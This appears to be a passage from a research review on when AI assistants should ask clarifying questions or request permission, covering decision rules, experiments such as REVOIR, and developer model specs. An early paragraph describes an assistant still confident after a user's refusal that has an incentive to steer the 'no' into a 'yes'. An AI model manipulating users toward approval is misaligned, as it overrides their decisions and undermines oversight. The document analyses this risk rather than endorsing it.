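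The ledger does not settle what counts as authorized. A user who says "book me a flight to London" has authorized a booking, and the assistant needs only information, not further permission, to choose the departure they would like. But the user may or may not have meant to authorize a £900 fare. The assistant has to interpret the request to find out, so its beliefs about the user still affect where it draws the limits of every permission. A designer can require the assistant to ask whenever the scope is unclear, but it will then ask more questions.

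The ledger also doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to steer the answer. *AssistanceZero (2025)* argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant and the user share a goal. But an assistant that is still 84% sure after a "no" expects to gain 6.8 by turning it into a "yes", and it expects the user to benefit. Asking for permission protects the user only if the assistant also meets the second requirement for corrigibility and puts the question fairly.

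The rules therefore lead to different behaviour from an assistant that is 99% sure its user would approve of an action:

| What the assistant is designed to do | Does it ask first? | What does it do after a "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | Only if 0.08 bits is above its threshold | Updates its belief, with no rule about stopping |
| Reduce expected regret | Only if asking costs less than 0.1 | Carries on if that still looks better than stopping |
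| Reduce maximum regret | Yes, unless it tolerates a loss of 10 | Stops, if it takes the answer as accurate |
| Obtain permission | Yes, unless the user has already authorized the action | Stops, whatever it believes |

An appropriately deferential assistant asks when it is unsure under the first three rules, and leaves the decision to whoever is entitled to make it under the last. Only the last rule still binds an assistant that is wrongly confident.

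### What developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains both ideas. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The chain of command also covers requests that leave details open. OpenAI expects a model carrying out tasks to fill in those details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A model following this guidance would not ask about every gap, and would take more care over gaps that affect what it does to the world.

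OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Better use of context reduces the need to ask for information.

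The revision also strengthened the rules on authority. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a new principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them. The principle applies when people intervene, however confident the model is.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticized many of the new examples for giving little guidance on hard cases, because the considerations in them all point to the same answer. A purchase that the user would almost certainly approve, but has not approved, is one such hard case.

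Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives priority to supporting human oversight, even when the model has no doubts about its own judgement, because people do not have the model's evidence and need to be able to trust it anyway. For everyday work, the constitution warns that waiting for a person's reply can waste a lot of time, and encourages the model to keep working productively in the meantime.

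### The cost of asking too often

Tang and colleagues list interruption, the effort of answering and the loss of privacy among the drawbacks of an assistant that takes the initiative. Frequent requests for permission have another drawback, because a request works only if the user considers it. Suppose a user who gets too many requests approves half of them without reading. For the action with a 0.6 probability of being good, asking is then worth 2 more than acting at once, instead of 4. Each needless request can make the next important one less useful, and a rule that scores questions one at a time leaves out this loss.

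An assistant can also defer to the user by acting first and accepting corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include this option in their calculation and note that a question often adds nothing when the user can easily correct the result. Suppose that answering a question and correcting a draft each take the user one unit of effort, and that the first draft is right six times in ten. Asking first takes one unit every time, while drafting first takes 0.4 units on average. Acting first works for a draft that nobody else has seen, but not for a payment, because a later complaint doesn't give the assistant the permission it lacked, and some actions can't be undone.

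A user can avoid most repeated requests by granting permission in advance, for example by letting an assistant spend up to £300 on travel this month. The assistant can then book within that limit until the money runs out, the month ends or the user withdraws the permission, asking only for information that would improve its choice. A broader permission avoids more requests, but it also covers more purchases that the user did not have in mind when granting it.

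## What experiments with language-model assistants show

An assistant that scores questions by the value of information can answer about as well as one that uses information gain, while asking fewer questions. The closest comparison comes from REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions and household tasks, using language models with no special training in when to ask.

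One of the factual questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and there are television versions too. The user has one version in mind but hasn't said which.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

REVOIR uses the same language model for each of these steps:

1. It lists five things the user might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The ratings, rescaled to add up to 1, are its belief about the user.
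2. It drafts an answer and rates how well that answer would serve a user with each of the five meanings. The weighted average of these ratings is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions and simulates how a user with each meaning would reply to each question.
4. After each simulated reply, it revises its belief, drafts a new answer and rates it. The weighted average over the replies is the value of asking that question.
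5. It subtracts penalties for long messages, then asks the best question if doing so has a higher value than answering now. After the real reply, it starts again.

The penalties depend on word budgets that the user sets, such as 100 words to read and 50 to write per message. The penalty is 0 for a message within its budget and rises to 1 at twice the budget. A short question therefore incurs no penalty, even if it interrupts the user at a bad moment.

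### The same assistant with a different score

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version called REIGN, which scores questions by information gain instead of by the ratings of drafted answers. The rest of the method, including the word penalties, stays the same, so any difference in results should come from the change in scoring.

The test set had 380 pairs, each with a question and an intended meaning. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who knew the intended meaning and answered the assistant's questions. It also graded the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1 against a reference. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, REVOIR, REIGN and a simpler rule that asks until entropy is low enough gave similarly correct answers. REIGN and the simpler rule, both based on entropy, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

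The researchers published more detailed figures for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the first answer was final:

| Word budget (to read / to write) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: correctness | REIGN: questions | REIGN: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 9.06 | 0.536 |

The model scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it had the reference answer to reword, and even REVOIR's questions closed less than half of that gap. REVOIR and REIGN differ little in correctness. When the budget is generous, REIGN asks many more questions because it continues as long as it can reduce its uncertainty, even if its answer would stay the same. This difference disappears when the budget is tight.

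When there was no penalty for asking questions, REVOIR scored lower than an assistant that sampled 20 responses from the small model, took a vote on whether to ask, and had a judge pick the best response. That assistant scored 0.564 but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR. REVOIR scored highest once the researchers subtracted more than 0.008 from correctness for each question.

A user who strongly dislikes questions may be better off with none. On the tightest budget, REVOIR asked an average of 1.94 questions and raised correctness by 0.042 over a direct answer, or about 0.022 per question. A user who would give up more correctness than that to avoid a question would do better with the direct answer.

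An assistant can also cover several possible meanings of a request in one answer instead of asking which one the user meant. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions. It tended to give long answers, such as a list of four actors who had played Santa in different versions, and the grader did not penalize length. A short list like this can serve the user well, but writing twelve reports would be a poor substitute for asking which one the user wants.

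### More reasoning, fewer questions

REVOIR forces the model to estimate what a question would achieve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried prompting models to reason and then decide whether to ask. Above low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its correctness did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers concluded that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information.

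The effect is not universal. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high increased the share of ambiguities it caught from 37% to 47%. Agents in that test had to search for information and check for ambiguity at several points during the search, so noticing ambiguities was a larger part of the task.

### Preferences in the kitchen

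The household test used a text simulation of a home with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to make breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Its score was the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfied. These are the results for simulated users whose preferences did not appear in any examples the assistant had seen:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
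|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason and decide | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Ask at every opportunity | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who did appear in the examples, REVOIR reached 58.8%, compared with 44.1% for the fine-tuned model, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It had to ask them all before starting work, while the other methods could ask questions while working.

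This is strong evidence that an assistant can learn a lot from two questions, but it doesn't show that choosing them by value of information was responsible for the result. The researchers did not run REIGN on this task. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that asked 22 questions, so some of its advantage must have come from how it used the answers.

Much of that advantage depended on how REVOIR represented the user. The successful version kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule for asking questions, but each of its hypotheses was a whole set of preferences. Without examples, that version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than a model prompted to reason and decide.

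### When the user can correct the result

Most research on clarifying questions assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. REVOIR instead counts the benefit of a later correction as part of the value of acting first:

value of acting = reward now + P(correction) × (reward after correction − cost of correction)

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and replying to a question costs the user 0.1. Asking first is then worth 0.9. The value of acting first depends on what happens after a mistake:

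| What happens after a wrong answer | Value of acting first | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the answer is final | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The user always corrects it, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| The user always corrects it, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The user corrects half of such mistakes, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.90 |

Even if the user corrects every mistake, asking first is better once the penalty for a correction exceeds about 0.33, as it might when the user must read a long report to find the mistake.

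Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated user correct wrong answers. With the small Llama model and the largest word budget, REVOIR cut its questions from 5.57 to 2.58 and received 1.27 corrections, so the total number of questions and corrections fell to 3.85. On the tightest budget, it asked half as many questions as before, but corrections raised the total slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. REIGN's total rose on every budget. REIGN's best run was slightly more accurate than REVOIR (a correctness of 0.577 compared with 0.569), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with REVOIR's 3.6.

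The formula needs an estimate of how likely the user is to correct the assistant. REVOIR uses one minus the probability of the most likely meaning, which is 0.3 in the example. This assumes that users correct every misunderstanding, but real users let some pass. In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people made animated sketches with an AI system that proposed each step. They often accepted imperfect proposals because a better one wasn't worth the wait. An assistant that takes silence as approval would overestimate how well its proposals matched what they wanted.

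Mistakes also become harder to correct as more work builds on them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of clarification at different stages of tasks with hundreds of steps. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that waited until after the midpoint to ask did worse than agents that never asked.

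Agents also did better in software projects when they asked their questions before starting work. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking as they coded. With one model, 30 projects passed only when the agent asked everything first, and seven passed only when it could keep asking. With another model, the figures were 29 and three. The agents seemed to have trouble fitting late answers into code they had already written. Acting before asking therefore suits short answers and drafts much better than long projects.

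### Fixed thresholds and changing stakes

In *Value of Information*, Dong and colleagues built an assistant that uses a language model to assign probabilities to what the user might want and to simulate the possible answers to a few closed questions. They compared their rule with assistants that ask a fixed number of questions or keep asking until the model reports enough confidence in its answer.

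They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices
- shopping online from instructions with some details removed

The assistant matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the flight task, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it earned an average reward of 0.36 after about 1.5 questions. Always asking four questions earned the same reward. Asking until the model was 90% confident took 2.8 questions and earned 0.24, because greater confidence did not reliably lead to a better choice.

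The stakes also affected when the assistant stopped. Correctly identifying the animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. In one pair of conversations, the assistant stopped after eight questions about the animal, when it had the right answer but was only 55% confident. Under a rule requiring 90% confidence, it would have continued to question 17. In the medical conversation, the same rule would have made it stop after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. Instead, it continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

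The advantage did not hold at every penalty. These are the combined scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and medical tasks:

| Penalty per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

The assistant in the last row did worse on average than one that never asks. It must have overestimated how much its questions would help, because with accurate estimates it would have asked only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. Any method that relies on a model's own beliefs runs this risk.

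The count of 18 also seems to include some small shortfalls as ties. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01, for example, the assistant scored 14.14 on the combined tasks, while a fixed 20 questions scored 14.40. Even so, the assistant needed no tuning, while the best fixed rule changed with the task and the penalty. None of the alternatives chose questions by information gain, so the experiments support the value of information only over common stopping rules.

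### How realistic the simulated users were

No real user took part in either set of experiments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against people, who read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user's judgment matched theirs in 72 of 89 cases. But the people were satisfied in 74 of those cases, so a simulated user that accepted every answer would have matched them slightly more often.

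The simulated user rejected ten answers that people would have accepted, and accepted seven of the 15 that people would have rejected. The ten needless rejections suggest that real users would offer fewer corrections than the experiments assumed.

People also compared pairs of answers. They had no preference in 39 of 96 comparisons, and the automatic grader agreed with their preference in 41 of the other 57. The reduction in questions is the more convincing result, because users might not notice a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in average correctness but would notice being asked nine questions instead of five.

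Another concern is that REVOIR rated its own drafts by criteria much like the grader's, so it was estimating something close to its final score, while REIGN was not. This is a fair test of how well the value of information works when the assistant has criteria for a good result, but a real user's standards may be harder to predict.

Dong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by setting their own rewards for animals and diagnoses. But a designer who values a diagnosis at ten times as much as an animal has already decided how much more the assistant should ask about the diagnosis. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can estimate such ratios well for requests from real users.

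REVOIR's performance relative to other methods stayed about the same when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR was given no indication that users might do this.

### What people do in the assistant's place

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied how people decide whether to ask for clarification. In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two kinds of drinks, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four of each. In some cases the customer was equally likely to want either kind, and in others the customer was almost certain to want one of them. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

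With the longer menu, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. They tended to list everything on the shorter menu instead of asking, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. A complete answer that was short enough made the question unnecessary, as with Gemini's list of actors.

The researchers modelled these choices with expected regret. Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ (delta) the cost of listing everything. Listing only the right kind is worth 1, listing only the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ. Listing the likelier kind then has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. The expected regret of the best reply is the smaller of the two, and the probability of asking rises with it:

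P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(ER − c)))

Here ER is that expected regret, *c* is the level at which people ask half the time, and τ (tau) sets how sharply asking increases around it. Fitting the model to the data gave average estimates of 3.6 for τ and 0.18 for *c*. With the average estimates of ε and δ, the formula gives these results:

| Menu | What the customer wants | Expected regret | Probability of asking |
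|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fairly clear | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Unclear | 0.11 | 44% |
| Long | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 49% |
| Long | Unclear | 0.32 | 62% |

The model reproduced how often people asked clarifying questions, but it fitted the full set of replies less well, partly because people who listed one kind of drink tended to choose the kind mentioned last.

The expected-regret model also fitted much better than three alternatives, but these were weak. One removed the penalty for a long answer and another removed the uncertainty. Either change reduces expected regret to zero in all four conditions, so those two versions predict the same rate of asking in every condition. The third averaged regret over all replies, including bad ones. None based the decision to ask on entropy, so the comparison doesn't show that people follow expected regret instead of a rule that combines uncertainty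 with effort.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to respond in various ways to a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Other scenarios risked a more serious mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes raised the rated likelihood of asking a clarifying question by about 4.5 points out of 100, which a theory based on expected regret would predict.

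Uncertainty had a larger but less regular effect. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from a little to a lot raised it by only 0.03. That second step, from two possible cabinets to three, increases the chance of opening the wrong one from one half to two thirds, and entropy from 1 bit to 1.58. If either score directly measured the urge to ask, the rating should have risen more.

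Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and compare the possible actions only if they do. Such a threshold could explain why more uncertainty made little difference once people were already inclined to ask. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it, because they fitted their model only to the first experiment. The participants also imagined themselves as the helper, and may have felt differently about answering the questions.

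### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions of ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which Baumann and colleagues note is much lower than the rate in Anthropic's data. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain part of the difference. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting it, rejecting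 its work or reporting a failure.

Many of these complaints concerned faults that no question would have prevented, so it doesn't follow that the agent should have asked 15 times as often. The typical turn also lasted only about 20 seconds, so a user could often correct a mistake before much work was wasted. The case for asking is stronger in the rare turns that run for most of an hour.

Other agents differ widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. In 300 sessions where the agents could ask at any time, Gulati and colleagues found that some models never asked and one asked in 52% of sessions. None of the models asked at the times when clarification helped most.

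Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of Claude Code's stops. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These are choice queries like the ones Viappiani and Boutilier studied. Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to ask for approval before an action in 11%.

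## Whether the answer will be used once or many times

The seat question was worth nothing in the flight example because both flights had only aisle seats left. Suppose the user will take ten more trips with the same assistant, each with a choice of seat, and that the right seat is worth 3. An assistant that guesses is right half the time, so it loses an average of 1.5 per trip, or 15 in total. Asking about the seat today avoids that whole loss, while asking about the deadline saves only 8. An assistant that considers all eleven bookings therefore asks about the seat first, as would one that maximizes information gain.

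The figure of 15 holds only if the assistant has no other way to learn about seats. If the user would complain about a wrong seat, the assistant would know the preference after one trip, and asking in advance would save only 1.5. The preference can also change. If there is a one in ten chance that it switches before each trip, the answer loses a fifth of its remaining value each time and saves only about 5.4 in total, so the deadline question is once again worth more. Boutilier listed changing preferences among the problems his approach to elicitation had yet to solve.

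The assistant could also wait to ask until the first trip with a choice of seat and still save 15. But if each question carries a penalty of 3, an assistant that judges every booking separately never asks, because the answer saves only 1.5 on each booking, and so it loses 15 over the ten trips.

### Regret over all the decisions ahead

Asking about seats for the sake of later trips is still a way to reduce regret. The assistant adds up the regret from every booking it expects to make, which is 8 for today and 10 × 1.5 for the later trips, or 23 in all.

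*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) compares two decision problems that depend on the same unknown facts. It proves that every possible question is worth at least as much in the first problem as in the second if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision problem, with the payoffs added together. Later trips can therefore never make a question less valuable.

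The proof uses V(b), the expected utility of the best action under a belief *b*. Each action's expected utility is a straight line (or a flat plane) as the probabilities change. V equals the highest of these at each belief, so it is convex, meaning that it only bends upward. A question's value is the average rise in V, so it depends on how sharply V bends. Every question is worth at least as much in the first problem as in the second exactly when the first problem's V minus the second's is also convex. Any such difference is again the highest of a set of lines, and each line can serve as an action in the new decision problem that is added to the second.

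The decisions have to be separate, so that today's choice doesn't limit the later ones. Adding an option to today's decision doesn't reliably have the same effect. Suppose the assistant can now also book a flexible ticket, worth 99 to a user without a deadline and 79 to a user with one. It can then get 97 on average without asking. Perfect information still yields 98, so the value of asking about the deadline falls from 8 to 1.

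As the later decisions become more varied, reducing total regret becomes more like reducing uncertainty. Two users who need the same flight today will probably need different things at some point, so more of the differences between users start to matter. For a single yes-or-no fact, the two scores can even coincide. Let *p* be the probability that the fact is true, and suppose the assistant faces many decisions about whether to do something that is right only if it is true. Each decision has its own break-even probability *t*. Acting wrongly loses *t*, and wrongly holding back loses 1 − t, so the expected regret of the better choice is the smaller of t(1 − p) and (1 − t)p. Adding up these regrets over all values of *t*, with a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), gives

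∫₀¹ min[t(1 − p), (1 − t)p] / (t(1 − t)) dt = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the fact, computed with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. An assistant that expects this mix of decisions would rank questions about the fact in the same order under either score.

When the assistant could ask about several facts, the scores agree only if similar amounts depend on each fact. If the right seat were worth 1 instead of 3, the seat answer would save 5 over the ten trips and the deadline question would come first, even though the entropies would not change.

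### Answers that matter only together

Two questions about a single decision, like the three questions about work, may be useful only when asked together. Suppose an assistant is booking travel for two colleagues, each equally likely to want to leave on Thursday or Friday. A group fare is worth 10 if they leave on the same day, a split fare is worth 10 if they leave on different days, and each is worth 0 otherwise. Flexible tickets are worth 6 either way. Without asking, the assistant buys flexible tickets, because the other two fares each have an expected utility of 5.

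If the first colleague says Thursday, the second is still equally likely to want either day, so the assistant still buys flexible tickets. The same is true if it asks only the second. Either answer alone adds no value, but together they show which fare is worth 10, a gain of 4. A myopic assistant that reduces regret evaluates each question separately and asks neither, while one that maximizes information gain asks both because each answer resolves 1 bit of uncertainty about what the colleagues want.

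Information gain works here only because it covers everything the colleagues might want. An assistant that measures only its uncertainty about which special fare is right gains nothing from the first answer, which leaves the chances even. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proved that in some problems with *n* possible hypotheses, this narrower form of information gain requires on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best policy. They also found that the myopic value of information can perform poorly.

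They also showed how the broader form can fail. Suppose there are 100 equally likely types of user, 99 of which need the same action, and each question asks whether the user is one particular type. The best policy is to ask about the exceptional type and then act. But every question provides the same number of bits, so an assistant that tries to identify the user's type may leave the exceptional type until last and ask about 50 questions on average. A myopic assistant that reduces regret handles this case correctly, because only one question can change its action.

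### Looking more than one question ahead

An assistant that looks two questions ahead would find that the colleagues' answers are worth 4 together. But the computation grows quickly the further it looks. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from, it has to evaluate 20 possible beliefs to look one question ahead, 360 to look two ahead and 5,760 to look three ahead. Even looking three ahead may not be enough. If the right fare depended on whether an even number of four colleagues wanted to leave on Thursday, any three answers would be worthless without the fourth.

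Sometimes the assistant can ask both questions in one message. The combined question has four possible answers, and even the myopic calculation gives it a value of 4. If one user knew both facts, the assistant could also show that user the fares and let them choose. Here, neither colleague can choose alone because neither knows what the other wants.

Boutilier's planning approach counts the value of follow-up questions. To show why this is needed, he gave an example with six outcomes, which we can picture in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, valuing each at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user likes. For each pair, the program can make a decision that leads at random to one of the two outcomes. It can also choose a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

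One answer can narrow the possibilities to two overlapping pairs at best. The program would then have an even chance of picking the right pair, so its expected utility would be (0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.725, which is less than the utility of the safe outcome. A program using the one-step rule of Chajewska and colleagues therefore asks nothing. In the two runs that Boutilier describes, his program identified the pair after two or three questions. Identifying the pair raises expected utility by about 0.2, while each question lowers it by only 0.02.

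The program does most of its computing before anyone uses it. For a problem with only four outcomes, this took more than three hours on a computer of the time, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. This kind of planning is still hard to apply to open-ended conversation, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe REVOIR's one-step estimate as "tractable but myopic".

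### Narrowing the user down to one region

Another remedy is to keep choosing one question at a time but change how each question is scored. Golovin and colleagues' method draws a line between every two types of user who need different actions, and weights it by the product of the two types' probabilities. When an answer rules out a type, the method removes every line attached to that type. It always asks the question expected to remove the most weight, and stops when no lines are left, because all the remaining types then need the same action.

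The two colleagues have four possible combinations of days, each with a probability of 1/4. Four lines, each with a weight of 1/16, connect the combinations that suit the group fare to those that suit the split fare. Whichever day the first colleague names, two combinations and one line remain, so the first question removes three quarters of the weight and the second removes the rest. The score therefore includes progress from the first answer that doesn't yet show up in the value of information.

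It can also reward irrelevant answers. In the original flight example, the seat question rules out half of the users with a deadline and half of those without, so it removes three quarters of the weight even though the answer doesn't affect the booking. The deadline question removes all the weight, so the assistant asks it first. But if the assistant couldn't ask about the deadline directly, it would ask the seat question before the weaker version of the work question, which removes only about half the weight.

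*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to cases where several actions would suit the same user. An action's decision region is the set of users for whom it would succeed. The program stops asking questions when a single region contains every user who is still possible. If "success" means regret within some tolerance, the program stops when one action's maximum regret is within that tolerance. The program links groups of *k* types of user that no single action would satisfy, and chooses questions to remove those links as quickly as it can. The number *k* is at most one more than the largest number of actions that suit any one user.

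The researchers tested this on a database of 1,682 films. A simulated user had one film in mind, answered each question by saying which of two films was closer to it, and would accept any film from a suitable category. With eight categories, the program took 6.7 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for the myopic value of information. With 12 categories and each film in four of them, the figures were 5.3 and 8.8. But when a robot hand had to locate a button by touch, the myopic rule did equally well. Javdani and colleagues attribute this to the task being short, since two or three touches were usually enough. The myopic rule may therefore do little harm in an assistant that would ask only two or three questions anyway.

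The method assumes that every answer is accurate, and its computing time can grow exponentially with *k*. On the films, computing time rose from 0.03 seconds when *k* was 2 to as much as two minutes when *k* was 5. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that if answers can be wrong, asking every available question may still leave some chance of choosing the wrong action. In that case, the program cannot wait until it has removed every link.

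### How good the guarantees are

Both methods have guarantees because their scores, unlike the value of information, show diminishing returns. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) defined this property, for questions chosen based on earlier answers, to mean that the expected gain from a question never rises as more answers come in. They proved that if a score has this property and no answer is expected to lower it, always asking the question with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average score for the same number of questions. The 63% applies to the weight of the links removed, which may differ from the share of regret removed.

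The guarantee about how many questions a program needs has had to be revised. Javdani and colleagues stated that theirs would ask, on average, at most

k ln(1/p_min) + 1

times as many questions as the best policy, where p_min is the probability of the rarest type of user. They relied on a theorem by Golovin and Krause whose proof contained an error, which other researchers pointed out in 2017. Golovin and Krause then published a weaker bound, the square of the original. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, proved a bound of four times the original, under a slightly narrower definition that still covers most applications.

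The original bound cannot be restored. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a problem where the original bound implies that choosing one step at a time is optimal, and proves that this policy costs at least 1.15 times as much as the best one. A computer search found a case where the ratio was 1.3. These examples also disprove the squared bound.

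The remaining bound is too loose to reassure a user, because with 1,000 equally likely types and a *k* of 2, it allows about 59 times as many questions as necessary. The film results are better evidence that the method can save questions in practice.

### Maximum regret against entropy

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) directly compares regret-based and entropy-based questions. Its program learns how a robot should move by showing a user two paths and asking which is better. The researchers assume that the user judges a path by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and the program learns the weights.

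Different weights often lead to the same best path. When the researchers drew 3,000 sets of weights at random for a driving task, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the path fell into a few clusters. They defined a path's regret as its cost under the user's true weights divided by the cost of the best path under those weights. To choose a question, the program scores pairs of paths that are each optimal for some set of weights. It adds the regret of choosing the first path when the second is right to the regret of the opposite mistake, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights. It shows the user the pair with the highest score. Unlike in pure minimax regret, a severe but very unlikely mistake counts for little.

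Wilde and colleagues compared this with the entropy method that Bıyık and colleagues had used to generate easy questions. They ran 200 trials of each of three simulations, with ten questions per trial and simulated users who sometimes answered wrongly:

- In a simple driving task with four features, entropy learned the weights more accurately. The regret method found good paths sooner, but entropy was slightly ahead after the last two questions.
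- In a driving task with more features, entropy started better but made little progress after the sixth question. It ended with a median path cost about 5% above the best, while the regret method was close to zero by the eighth.
- In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a site with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. Both methods learned the weights poorly, but the regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. After eight, entropy's path cost was still about 15% above the best on average, although its median error had reached zero.

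The regret method also asked questions that were at least as easy to answer, because two paths with high regret differ a lot in how well they suit the user. The simulated users picked the better path with these probabilities:

| Task | Entropy | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Simple driving | 84% | 94% |
| Driving with more features | 92% | 96% |
| Mobile robot | 99% | 99% |

No real people took part, so the results depend on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more.

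Wilde and colleagues then tested whether success in one situation predicts success in others. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users, and compared each estimate's weight error and path error in the original driving scene with its path errors in scenes where the other car started elsewhere. The original path error had a correlation of 0.92 with the path errors in the new scenes, but the weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. With more driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. Estimates with almost perfect weights did well everywhere, but the weights were rarely that accurate after a few questions.

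For the mobile robot, neither measure of error predicted performance on other routes. Each weight concerned one part of the site, so learning the user's wishes about one route revealed little about the others. The test compared the two measures regardless of which method produced the estimates, so it doesn't show that regret-based questions transfer better. It does suggest that answers from one task can help with another if the same preferences matter in both, as they do in the driving scenes. An assistant that expects many unrelated tasks would have to include them when it calculates regret.

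### The privacy cost of a full profile

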